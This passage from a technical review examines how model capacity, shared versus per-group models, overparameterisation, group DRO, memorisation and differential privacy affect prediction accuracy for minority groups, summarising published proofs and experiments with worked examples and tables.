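for each group, and prefers the model whose lowest score is highest. If the baseline is to ignore rainfall, the slope of 0.8 scores 0.96 for dry farms and −2.24 for wet ones. In a milder case, with a minority slope of 0.5, average-error training picks 0.95. Dry farms then get almost all of the possible improvement and wet farms 19% of it. A slope of two thirds would give each group 89%.

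A single model can do more harm when predictions are yes or no, because it can't give an answer halfway between the two groups'. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example with 604 people in one group and 600 in the other, whose answers follow opposite patterns with some exceptions. A model trained on either group alone gets a third of that group wrong. A single model trained on everyone, without data on group membership, follows the larger group's pattern because that group has four more people, and gets two thirds of the smaller group wrong. Requiring equal accuracy would leave each group with an error rate of 50%.

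Whether these failures come from a lack of capacity depends on the model's inputs. Suppose the only input is rainfall, and rainfall is distributed in the same way on both kinds of ground, so a farm's rainfall can't be used to tell which kind it has. The right prediction is x nine times in ten and −x one time in ten, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.8x. A network with a billion parameters would learn the same line. The minority's error of 3.24 is then noise, and the remedy is another measurement, such as soil moisture.

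If the model also receives the type of ground, g (0 for dry, 1 for wet), the same 3.24 becomes underfitting. A linear model of the form wx + cg + d still can't fit every farm, because it can move the wet farms' line up or down but can't give it a different slope from the dry farms' line. With a term that multiplies g by x, the model can learn x − 2gx, which fits every farm.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, define the "cost of coupling" as the gap in average error between the best shared model and the best set of separate models, one per group, from the same class, for the population where that gap is largest. They prove that this gap is at least one quarter for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, even when the shared model takes each person's group as an input.

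The result for decision trees depends on their limited size. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a tree with 2ˢ endpoints has room for s questions per person. Suppose that in some population the right answer depends on s features and also on the group. A separate tree for each group has just enough questions. A shared tree of the same size is one question short, so it can include the group only by leaving out another question. Dwork and colleagues constructed such populations as worst cases for the proof, and the theorem does not show how often real populations resemble them.

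### When average-error training is already enough

If sharing a model can do so much damage, one response is to train for the worst-served group directly. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, minimise the largest group error instead of requiring equal errors, which a developer could achieve by making the model worse for everybody else. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove that ordinary average-error training gives the same worst-group error if two conditions hold:

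1. The model class contains a function that identifies each person's group from the features.
2. The class is expressive enough to combine its own members. If it contains f, g and h, it also contains h(x)f(x) + (1 − h(x))g(x).

If h identifies the group, the second condition means that a model in the class can apply f to one group and g to the other. When both conditions hold, training to minimize average error gives each group the lowest training error that any model in the class could give it.

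The proof is by contradiction. Suppose average-error training, which finds the model in the class with the lowest average error, produced one that was not the best available for some group. Replacing its predictions for that group with those of the group's best model, and leaving its other predictions unchanged, would give another model in the class with lower average error, so the first model could not have had the lowest.

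In the farm example, a single slope fails the second condition, and a flexible curve that uses only rainfall fails the first. A model with a slope for each type of ground has no error on either type, even though training gives wet farms no special priority. Decision trees of unlimited depth meet the second condition, and Singh and colleagues say neural networks do too, since a large enough network can approximate almost any function.

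A shared model can serve part of a group well without identifying every member. If some function in the class picks out at least half of a group and no outsiders, training to minimize average error serves those members as well as the group's own best model would. No group loses by sharing a model if the features already contain everything that group membership would reveal about the answer, and training finds the best possible prediction for each set of features.

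The theorem concerns error on the training examples. A network that memorises them all has zero training error for every group, which is consistent with the theorem, but it can still perform poorly on new people from one group, as Bell and Sagun's shared network did.

Singh and colleagues tested the result on 36 combinations of data set and grouping, mostly census, financial and hospital records, with groups such as sex, race or age. They gave every model the group as an input, so the first condition held by design. They trained five types of model, from logistic regression to random forests (collections of decision trees) and neural networks, and compared the worst group's results under ordinary training with its results under two alternatives, Diana and colleagues' algorithm and a separate model for each group. They then tested statistically whether ordinary training trailed by less than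 one percentage point on average across the data sets.

On people held back for testing, ordinary training passed on accuracy for all five types of model and against both alternatives. Even logistic regression passed, although it cannot give each group its own slopes. It did not pass against worst-group training on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

Singh and colleagues varied capacity by limiting the depth of a decision tree, the number of questions in a row used to make a prediction. Their tests showed that the two kinds of training were equivalent in accuracy at depths of eight and four, but did not show this at two. They took this as a sign that the result weakens as models get simpler. The evidence is thin, because the result was stronger at four than at eight, and a failure to show equivalence doesn't establish a difference.

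These tests are some evidence against the capacity claim for ordinary tables of records with the group supplied as an input, where simple shared models seldom did much worse than the alternatives. But the tests averaged over data sets, which could hide a single data set in which one group fared badly. Diana and colleagues' algorithm also isn't guaranteed to work with neural networks, and some of the networks it trained had very low accuracy, which made ordinary training look better by comparison.

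### Simple rules for choosing applicants

Dry and wet farms follow different rules, but a simple model can also hurt a group that follows the same rule as everyone else. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) prove this in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*.

In their model, an organisation such as a college fills a fixed share of places, the admission rate, from a pool of applicants. Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. An applicant's true quality depends only on the features, so two people with the same features are equally good whatever their group. Group D is disadvantaged because its members are less likely to have the features that go with high quality. The better a set of features, the higher the ratio of A applicants to D applicants who have it.

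A scoring rule sorts applicants into cells and scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average quality. The organisation admits people starting with the highest-scoring cell and working down. A rule is simple if each cell fixes some features and ignores the rest, as in "good exam results, any essay", and at least one cell mixes people of different quality. This covers any rule that drops variables and any short decision tree. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, the average quality of the people it admits, and its equity, the share of them who come from group D.

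Their first theorem is that every simple rule is strictly improvable, meaning that some other rule is at least as efficient and as equitable at every admission rate, and better on both at some rate. Someone who cares about efficiency, equity, or any mixture of the two therefore has no reason to prefer the simple rule for its results.

The other theorem concerns rules that ignore group membership and put people of different quality in the same cell. If the organisation splits each cell by group, efficiency rises and equity falls. An organisation that cared only about quality would gain nothing by asking about an applicant's group if it had full information, but it does gain once the rule is simplified, at the expense of group D.

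Their example is a college that stops reading admission essays. This harms disadvantaged students who write excellent essays, because the college no longer sees their work. If strong essays are also rarer in group D, perhaps because its schools have less money, a student's group then helps predict the quality of their unread essay.

These numbers fit their worked example, with exam results and essays as the two features. Each group has 500 applicants, and only those with both good exams and a strong essay count as strong applicants. In group A, 360 have both, 90 have only good exams, 40 have only a strong essay and 10 have neither. In group D, the numbers are 10, 40, 90 and 360, in the same order. The college has 370 places and draws lots among applicants with equal scores.

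| What the college does | Strong students admitted | Students admitted from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at exams only | 273.8 | 37 |
| Looks at exams, but first admits the 10 strong D applicants | 274.5 | 39.4 |
| Looks at exams and group | 296 | 0 |
| Looks at exams and essays | 370 | 10 |

The figures are averages over the lottery. On exams alone, 450 A applicants and 50 D applicants tie. Among them, 80% of the A applicants and 20% of the D applicants are strong, so a college that wants strong students and can see the group will fill every place from A. If it also reads the essays, knowing the group gives it no further information.

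The full model, which uses the essays, also admits far fewer D applicants than the simple exam rule does, so it doesn't beat the exam rule on both counts. A college could reasonably believe that simplicity had made admissions fairer. The rule in the second row does beat the exam rule on both counts. Its advantage is tiny at 370 places but large at 10, where it admits ten strong students, all from group D, while the exam rule admits on average 7.4 strong students and one from group D.

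The proof generalises that second row. When a cell contains both groups, Kleinberg and Mullainathan either promote a few of its best D applicants or demote a few of its worst A applicants, and show that one of these moves always improves both measures. The hard case is a rule in which every cell that mixes qualities contains only one group. For this case, they use the disadvantage condition to show that some A applicants must score higher than D applicants with identical features, then move a few people to correct the order. The improved rule may use group membership to help group D and may treat some people with identical features differently, as a lottery would.

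They see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on American laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race.

The theorems are narrower than the paper's title. They concern ranking people for a limited number of places, so the harm is one of allocation, and equity is measured by admissions rather than errors. They use one definition of simplicity, based on cells, which excludes weighted scores such as the line through the farms. They also assume that each cell's average is known exactly, so they don't cover the effects of scarce data.

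The disadvantage condition is also strong. Group A must be better represented at every step up in quality, so a lower average for group D isn't enough. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, group A's average quality is 0.182 and group D's is 0.174, but D applicants do better than A applicants both among those who have the more important feature and among those who lack it. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when the population is divided. It can then be impossible to improve a simple rule on both counts, and using group membership can help group D. They leave open how far the condition can be weakened.

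### A model for each group

The most direct way to avoid the accuracy lost when groups share a model is to train a separate model for each group, which Dwork and colleagues call decoupling. Their procedure trains several candidate models for each group, each approving a different number of people, and then picks the combination that scores best on a joint measure of accuracy and fairness that the designer specifies.

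A small group may have too few examples for a model of its own, so they let it borrow. The group's model minimises

errors in the group + θ × errors outside it,

where θ = 0 ignores everybody else and θ = 1 counts all examples equally. The right value depends on the group's size and on how differently the groups behave. They measure that difference by how far the gap in error between any two models can vary from group to group. Their bound on the error favours θ = 0 once the group has enough examples. With a million candidate models and 95% confidence, that takes about 3,500 examples if the gap varies by up to 0.1, and about 220 if it varies by up to 0.4. Groups that differ a lot should separate early, and groups that differ a little should keep sharing.

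They tested the method on about 45 public data sets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature as a stand-in for a protected trait and linear regression as the model. Decoupling with borrowing reduced the error on many of the data sets and increased it on fewer. On some data sets, a shared model that took the group as an input was significantly better than separate models trained without borrowing.

Separate models can therefore harm the people they are supposed to help. Ustun and colleagues require two guarantees before separate models are used. Each group must do at least as well with its own model as with a shared model that ignores groups (rationality) or with any other group's model (envy-freeness). The number of examples a group needs for these guarantees grows with the inverse square of its advantage on the training data, so half the advantage takes four times as many examples.

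Their method splits the population one trait at a time, for example by sex and then by age, and discards any arrangement that breaks a guarantee on data held back from training. They compared it with other methods on five data sets with 4 to 12 groups each. Training a separate logistic regression for every group broke at least one guarantee in three of the five data sets. The new method broke none, and in a data set on sleep apnoea it cut one group's error rate by 30.8 percentage points with only two models. However, the tests count a violation only if it is statistically significant, which is hard to show for a small group. A guarantee against harm also doesn't make accuracy equal, and in the census data the largest gap in accuracy between groups grew by 1.9 points.

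Many developers take an easier approach and give one simple model the group as an extra input. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that this can leave a group worse off than a model without that input. One example is the farm problem with group labels added. The model gives each of three groups its own starting level but the same slope, which suits two groups and fails the third. In a real model that screens for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9% and for men under 30 from 23.9% to 26.7%.

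They then used logistic regression to compare methods on six sets of clinical records. The last two columns of the table show how the error rate changes when each group gets its own model instead of a shared one that ignores groups.

| Records (patients) | Error, one model told the group | Error, a model per group | Best result for any group | Worst result for any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea (1,152) | 34.2% | 26.2% | 21.7 points lower | 7.8 points higher |
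| Cardiac, eICU database (1,341) | 29.1% | 29.5% | 13.0 points lower | 8.6 points higher |
| Cardiac, MIMIC database (5,289) | 23.3% | 21.4% | 7.9 points lower | no change |
| Heart disease (181) | 19.7% | 15.8% | 10.6 points lower | 8.4 points higher |
| Hospital mortality (25,366) | 23.6% | 20.2% | 20.8 points lower | 0.6 points higher |
| Severity score, by HIV status and age (7,797) | 18.9% | 18.5% | 3.5 points lower | 23.3 points higher |

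Separate models lowered the overall error in five of the six data sets, which suggests that the shared models were underfitting some groups. The largest data set shows hardly any harm. The last row shows that a large total doesn't help if one group within it is small, and HIV-positive patients over 30 were among those who did worse. The heart disease figures deserve little weight because the test set was a fifth of 181 patients, or only about 36 people across four groups.

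The most extreme case is a model that predicts deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Even with each patient's race and sex as inputs, it was wrong for 55.5% of Black women, which is worse than tossing a coin. A separate model for Black women reduced their error by 33 points compared with the model that ignored groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no method that worked everywhere, so they recommend testing all three kinds of model on each group and using the best one for that group.

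### Small samples and the law

Splitting the data by group leaves less for each model as the number of groups grows. Two sexes, four races and five age bands make 40 groups, so 10,000 records leave an average of 250 for each, with far fewer for the rarest. People also belong to several groups at once, and *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that separate models need groups that don't overlap, whereas a shared model can handle overlapping groups and lets a small group benefit from data about related ones.

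The law may rule out separate models. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid using a different method for members of a protected group in tasks such as hiring, or even giving their attributes different weights. In the United States, Section 703(l) of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose hiring model counts as an employment test would have great difficulty defending separate versions for men and women.

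Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets a statistically sound credit score use age as long as age doesn't count against applicants 62 or over, but it generally forbids lenders to consider race or sex. In medicine, by contrast, many prediction models include sex and some include race, and the dispute is about whether race improves the predictions enough to justify its use. Suriyakumar and colleagues would include race only where there is evidence of a gain, but they would still collect it, because measuring a model's errors by race requires knowing patients' race.

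These limits affect simple models most. A linear model that isn't allowed to use group membership cannot give a group its own slope. A flexible model may be able to work out the group from other inputs and treat it differently without receiving the label, as in Singh and colleagues' first condition, though a court might still object to that. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) builds on Ustun and colleagues' guarantees for cases in which the developer has no group labels.

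## Experiments that change model size or limit memorisation

The proofs show that a simple shared model can fail a small group, but not how often real models do. To find out, researchers train several models on the same data, varying how much each can learn, and compare the errors by group. They have changed model size, penalised complicated fits, stopped training early and limited what a model can retain about any one person.

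### Small and large trees

Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, built small and large versions of the same kind of model and counted how often each predicted an outcome for a group. Their measure is

underestimation score = number in the group predicted to have the outcome / number in the group who have it.

A score of 1 means the model predicts the right number of cases, though not necessarily for the right people, and a score below 1 means it predicts too few.

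The first data set covers 48,842 American adults, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men do and 11% of the women. The models used gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A model with 5 trees was 85% accurate and one with 50 trees was 86% accurate. Both predicted too few high earners, especially among women. Although the small model was only one point less accurate, it underpredicted more, classifying 6% of women as high earners, little more than half the true share.

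Their second data set covers 7,214 defendants, and the task is to use seven features to predict who will reoffend. They compared a decision tree with 30 endpoints and one with 1,349. The small tree predicted too few repeat offenders, and the shortfall was worst among white defendants, who made up a third of the data and reoffended less often than the others (39% against 48%). A defendant benefits from being wrongly predicted not to reoffend, so this underfitting favoured the smaller group over the other defendants.

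The 30-endpoint tree was also more accurate on new defendants. The seven features are weak predictors of who will reoffend, so the large tree mostly learned chance patterns in its training data. A developer who followed standard practice and chose the tree that was more accurate on new people would pick the one that underestimated more. Cunningham and Delany conclude that measures against overfitting can increase this kind of bias.

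However, a low score does not prove underfitting. Suppose 30% of women with a certain job and education earn more than $50,000, and nothing else in the data separates them from the other 70%. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for all of them, which gives a score of zero at any model size. Rounding to the more likely answer lowers the score most for rare outcomes, and high earnings are rarer among women. Capacity can explain only the difference in score between the small and the large model.

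Cunningham and Delany also added an invented yes-or-no trait to two small data sets, of 403 and 440 records, and trained neural networks with penalties of different strengths on large weights. Strong penalties caused underfitting and lowered the scores. The group with the trait scored about the same as everyone overall when the trait was equally common among people with and without the desirable outcome, but lower when it was half as common among those with the outcome. With default settings, logistic regression, a neural network and two other methods underestimated the group, but three types of tree-based model did not. Cunningham and Delany call their results preliminary.

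### Larger networks that learn a shortcut

These results suggest that a larger model should be fairer. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the opposite for networks large enough to fit every training example.

The experiments used two image data sets, each with a misleading clue. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model must tell blond hair from other hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a model can do well by treating "woman" as evidence for "blond". Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. Each combination of answer and clue counts as a group, so each data set has four groups, and those in Waterbirds are not groups of people.

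They trained the networks with reweighting, a common remedy for imbalance, which minimises

average over examples of (loss / share of the data that belongs to the example's group),

where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Every group then has the same total influence. A photograph of a blond man counts about 117 times as much as it would in ordinary average-error training.

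| Training on CelebA | Size of network | Worst-group error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Every size tested | Over 50% | 4.6% at best |
| Reweighted | Smallest | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Reweighted | Large enough to fit every example | Over 60% | Lower than the smallest network's |
| Majority examples discarded | Large enough to fit every example | 15.1% | 11.1% |

Reweighting worked for the smallest network, which still misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. As the network grew, that training error fell to zero, while the worst group's error on new images more than doubled. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds, where worst-group error was 26.6% for a model that could not fit all the training examples and at least 42.4% for models that could.

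Reweighting stops working because a network that fits every example has almost no loss to multiply. If the loss on a blond man's photograph is close to zero, 117 times that loss is also close to zero. Many parameter settings of a large network fit the training data perfectly, and the example weights no longer influence which of them training finds. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training tends to find solutions that memorise few examples, which is a form of simplicity bias.

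An invented example shows why such a preference would hurt a minority. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for all 2,700 majority examples in a training set and the wrong answer for all 300 minority examples, while a genuine clue is right for 84% of each group. A network that relies on the shortcut has to memorise 300 exceptions, and one that relies on the genuine clue has to memorise 480. The network would therefore use the shortcut, fit all its training data and then fail on new members of the minority. Discarding 2,400 majority examples at random would leave 300 from each group. The shortcut would still require memorising 300 exceptions, but the genuine clue would require only 96.

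Subsampling, which discards majority examples, therefore beat reweighting in large networks, even though it used only 3.4% of the CelebA images. With subsampling, larger networks had lower error on average and for the worst group. Simulated data supported the explanation. Large models no longer did worse than small ones when the researchers replaced the shortcut with random noise or made the groups equal in size. They also proved that a large enough model can get at least two thirds of the worst group wrong where a reweighted model too small to memorise the training examples gets less than a quarter wrong. The theorem assumes that majority examples outnumber minority ones by at least 2,000 to 1.

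### Size under ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, concluded that larger models don't reduce accuracy on the worst group and sometimes improve it. They studied ordinary training because developers often don't know which group each example belongs to, and so can't reweight or subsample the groups. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model. They tested these on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negative words such as "never" are a misleading sign that the sentences contradict each other.

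Size made little difference to networks trained from random weights. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. On the CelebA tasks, size had no clear effect even with pretraining.

These results do not contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that ordinary training gave a high worst-group error at every size, over 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Pham and colleagues repeated that experiment and got similar figures. Under ordinary training, the rare group adds little to the training loss, so a small network does not fit it well. A large network fits it by memorising, so the error on new members of the group is high at either size. Reweighting makes the rare group count for more, so the small network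 fits it better and its error falls. Making the network larger removes this improvement, which ordinary training does not provide at any size.

The study by Pham and colleagues is also a weaker test of underfitting than its title suggests. They trained until the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly, so even the smallest networks were not underfitted in the narrow sense. Among pretrained networks, the gains from size may come from better features, since the larger networks had also learned more from their earlier training. Error rates that improved were often still high. In one comparison, ordinary training had a worst-group error of about 60% on Waterbirds, against about 15% for the robust optimisation method described below.

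Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed the question mathematically. In their setup, each group has its own list of slopes relating the features to the answer, as with the dry and wet farms but with many features instead of one. The angle between the two lists measures how far the groups' patterns agree, from identical at 0° to unrelated at 90° and opposite at 180°, as on the farms where rain helps one group and harms the other. Both groups have the same distribution of features, so a model cannot tell from the features who belongs to which group. This rules out the favourable case in Singh and colleagues' theorem, where a flexible model identifies the group and treats it separately.

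For predictions of a number, they found that enlarging a model that could already fit all its training data lowered the minority's error or left it unchanged, whatever the angle, though the error was still large when the patterns conflicted. In their simulations of yes-or-no predictions, enlarging the model always helped the majority, but it helped the minority only if the angle was below 90° and hurt it if the angle was above 90°.

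That condition may help explain the Waterbirds results. The bird points to the same answer in both groups, while the background points to opposite answers. If the background has more influence than the bird, the two patterns are more opposed than aligned, and a larger model should hurt the minority. If the bird has more influence, a larger model should help.

Pham and colleagues' experiments do not independently confirm this theory. Maity and colleagues first analysed ordinary linear regression and found that the minority's error rose with model size when the data contained little noise. This did not match the experiments, so they moved to a model closer to a neural network. They also warn against treating model size as a remedy, and recommend subsampling or robust optimisation instead. In their analysis, subsampling helped most when the groups' patterns were very different. When the patterns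 were similar, it could do slightly worse than ordinary training because it discarded useful data.

### Training for the worst group

Like Diana and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest average loss of any group. It does not set weights in advance.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to do this for neural networks. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it raises a group's weight in proportion to its current loss, then adjusts the network using the new weights. A group that is easy to fit soon has little influence, even if it is small. Training requires a group label for each example, but the finished model doesn't need one.

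They compared this with ordinary training under three conditions. In the first, the networks had the usual settings and could fit all the training images. In the second, a strong penalty on large weights prevented a perfect fit. In the third, they stopped training early. The table gives the worst group's error rate on training images and then on new ones.

| Data and condition | Ordinary: training images | Ordinary: new images | Group DRO: training images | Group DRO: new images |
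|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 0% | 40.0% | 0% | 23.1% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 64.3% | 78.7% | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 92.9% | 93.3% | 25.8% | 14.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 0.1% | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 59.6% | 62.2% | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 85.8% | 75.0% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The columns for ordinary training are some of the clearest evidence for the capacity claim. Once a network could no longer fit everything, training it to minimise average error left high error on the smallest group. On Waterbirds, training error under the strong penalty was only 2.4% on average but 64.3% for the worst group. Stopping early made the worst group's error even higher, as Hooker's argument about unusual examples would lead us to expect. But on a third data set, MultiNLI, early stopping made almost no difference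 to the worst group's error on new sentences.

The group DRO columns show that the penalty alone didn't cause the damage. With the same network and penalty, group DRO had a worst-group training error of 2.5% on Waterbirds and an average training error of 0.9%, both lower than with ordinary training. The network could therefore have fit both the majority and the minority better. Ordinary training produced a worse model for both because it minimises a loss plus a penalty rather than the error rate itself. Limited capacity created the conflict between the groups, and minimising the training objective resolved it at the minority's expense.

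Group DRO made no difference on CelebA under the usual settings, for the same reason that reweighting fails in large networks. The researchers say the same of Waterbirds, although their figures show worst-group error dropping from 40.0% to 23.1%. They conclude that group DRO needs a limit on how closely the network fits its data. The same limit harms a minority under ordinary training.

They also compared group DRO with reweighting, choosing the best settings for each method.

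| Data | Worst-group error, ordinary | Worst-group error, reweighted | Worst-group error, group DRO | Average error, ordinary | Average error, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.3% | 12.0% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| CelebA | 52.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| MultiNLI | 33.6% | 35.2% | 22.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% |

Reweighting did nearly as well as group DRO on the images but failed on the sentences. It gives every group equal influence, however hard the group is to fit, and on MultiNLI it appears to have overemphasised the rare group to the detriment of others. Group DRO raised the average error by 1.4 to 3.5 points, so the majority lost a little accuracy.

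Group labels are often missing. Training can instead give more weight to the examples the model gets wrong, but these include mislabelled examples, which a model should not learn. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) addresses this problem with an idea from compression. A second, smaller network chooses which examples get more weight, and the method limits how many bits of information it can use. "Birds on a land background" takes fewer bits to describe than a random list of mislabelled photographs, so the limit steers the extra weight towards groups that have something simple in common.

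On Waterbirds, this reduced the worst-group error from 29.0% under ordinary training to about 14%, and on CelebA from 53.1% to about 19%. Group DRO did better on both, reaching 8.9% and 11.6%, although the researchers describe their method as matching it. The method did nearly match group DRO on a collection of online comments (31.1% against 30.0%), and it beat its rivals when the researchers added wrong labels. On satellite photographs from different regions of the world, which have no obvious misleading clue, neither this method nor group DRO did better than ordinary training for the worst region. The second network would have difficulty finding a group of people with no simple feature in common, so the same limit that screens out wrong labels could screen out some minorities.

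### Why rare cases may need memorising

In these experiments, large networks memorised rare examples but still failed on similar new ones. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorising is nevertheless necessary for the best possible accuracy when data have a long tail.

He treats each class, such as "bird", as a mixture of many subpopulations, for example species photographed from particular angles, some common and many rare. A large data set will contain exactly one example of some subpopulations. A learner can't tell whether such an example comes from a type that will appear about once in every data set of that size or is an outlier that will almost never recur. Memorising an outlier gains almost nothing, but a learner that doesn't memorise the example of a recurring type will get that type wrong in future. The best policy is therefore to memorise both.

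Feldman defines how far a learner has memorised an example as

(chance of the right label when the example is in the training data) − (chance of the right label when it is left out).

A score near 1 means that the learner gets the example right only because it saw it. His main theorem, in its simplest form, is

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the learner fails to fit),

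where τ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. To see the scale, he takes 50,000 examples from 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common type is a tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type. Leaving one out costs about 0.47/50,000 in accuracy, so a learner that fits none of them has an error rate 7 or 8 points above the best possible.

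A hypothetical example shows how limiting memorisation can harm a minority more than a majority. Suppose that two groups each consist of 1,000 equally common types of person. The training data contain a random sample of 10,000 people from the majority, an average of ten per type, and 1,000 from the minority, an average of one per type. About 37% of the minority's types would appear exactly once and another 37% would not appear at all, while fewer than 0.1% of the majority's types would appear exactly once. A rule that prevented a model from memorising single examples would therefore barely affect its accuracy for the majority, but could make it inaccurate for more than a third of the minority's types.

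Feldman says his theory explains why restrictions on memorising, including privacy protections and model compression, have a larger effect on less frequent subgroups. In this account, the effect depends on both scarce data and limited capacity, since more data from the minority would remove the need to memorise and enough capacity would make memorising possible. Neither more capacity nor a better training objective would help with the 37% of types that the data do not contain.

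The argument assumes that learning one example improves predictions for others of its type. This is plausible for photographs of the same species but less so when the single example is unusual in several ways. The argument also assumes that most labels are right, because a learner that memorises the only example of a type also memorises its label, which does harm if the label is wrong. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far these theoretical settings apply to typical data sets.

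Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Retraining after removing each example in turn would have taken too long, so they trained many networks on random subsets of the data and compared those trained with and without a given example. They used handwritten digits and larger collections of photographs, including ImageNet. The memorised examples were a mixture of outliers, wrongly labelled images and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Removing them from the training data significantly reduced accuracy on new images. The researchers also found many pairs in which training on one unusual image led the networks to classify a visually similar test image correctly, as the theory predicts.

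This is good evidence that networks gain accuracy by memorising rare cases. However, those cases were unusual pictures of ordinary objects, and the researchers inferred the larger effect on under-represented groups rather than measuring it for groups of people. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

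Limiting memorisation could therefore improve accuracy for a minority if the network can learn a usable pattern instead, but would reduce it if no such pattern exists. In Waterbirds, the shape of the bird was a usable pattern, and a network that memorised the 56 exceptions could fit the training data without learning it. Feldman's theory concerns cases without one, where the label of a rare type can't be worked out from the other examples.

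### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits memorisation on purpose. It guarantees that a trained model would have been almost as likely to come out the same if any one person's data had been missing. Formally, for any two data sets that differ in one example and any set of possible results,

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

where δ is a tiny allowance and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, a label that the model would otherwise guess 1% of the time can rise to at most about 2.7% because of its own example, so the model cannot memorise it.

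At each step, ordinary training computes a gradient for each example in a batch, which is the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the loss on that example. The usual method of private training clips these gradients, shortening any that are longer than a fixed limit, so that no single example can have a large influence. It then adds random noise to their total to hide the influence that remains.

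Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Their clearest test used handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, left the other digits alone, and trained the same small network with and without differential privacy, at ε = 6.23. Privacy lowered the network's accuracy from 97% to 77% on 8s, but only from 99% to 98% on 2s.

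Clipping alone and noise alone each left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from combining them. Examples that a model has not yet learned have long gradients. Early in training, the average gradient for the rare digit had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits. With a limit of 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its size and one of length 3 to a third.

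The noise then obscures what remains of the gradients for 8s. A batch of 256 images contains two or three 8s and about 28 of each common digit. If the gradients for a digit all point in the same direction, they can add up to 28 units for a common digit but no more than two or three for the 8s, while the noise in any one direction is typically 0.8. The gradients for 8s were still very large after 60 passes through the data, so the network had not learned its training images of 8s. This is underfitting in the narrow sense, although the network had enough capacity to learn those images without the privacy restrictions. Longer training did not close the accuracy gap. Larger batches reduced it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

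At ε = 6.23, the factor e^ε is about 500, so the formal guarantee hardly limits memorisation. The accuracy loss on 8s at that setting came from how the method works, not from a mathematical conflict between privacy and rare cases.

The findings on faces and tweets that Hooker cited come from tests in the same study that were closer to real services. In one, a network learned to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. The test images had the same proportions, so only about 83 showed darker skin, and each error changed that group's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The other test, on the mood of tweets, used 60,000 in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. All the models learned the standard tweets almost perfectly. To speed up training, the researchers had added an emoji that revealed the correct answer to nine in ten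 tweets, so the size of the accuracy loss on African-American English tweets is weak evidence of how large it would be in a real service.

A group's size did not fully determine how much accuracy it lost. On a collection of nature photographs, private training did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare. In a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts, private training did worse than ordinary training for people with moderate vocabularies and much better for those with very small ones, because it favoured the most popular words.

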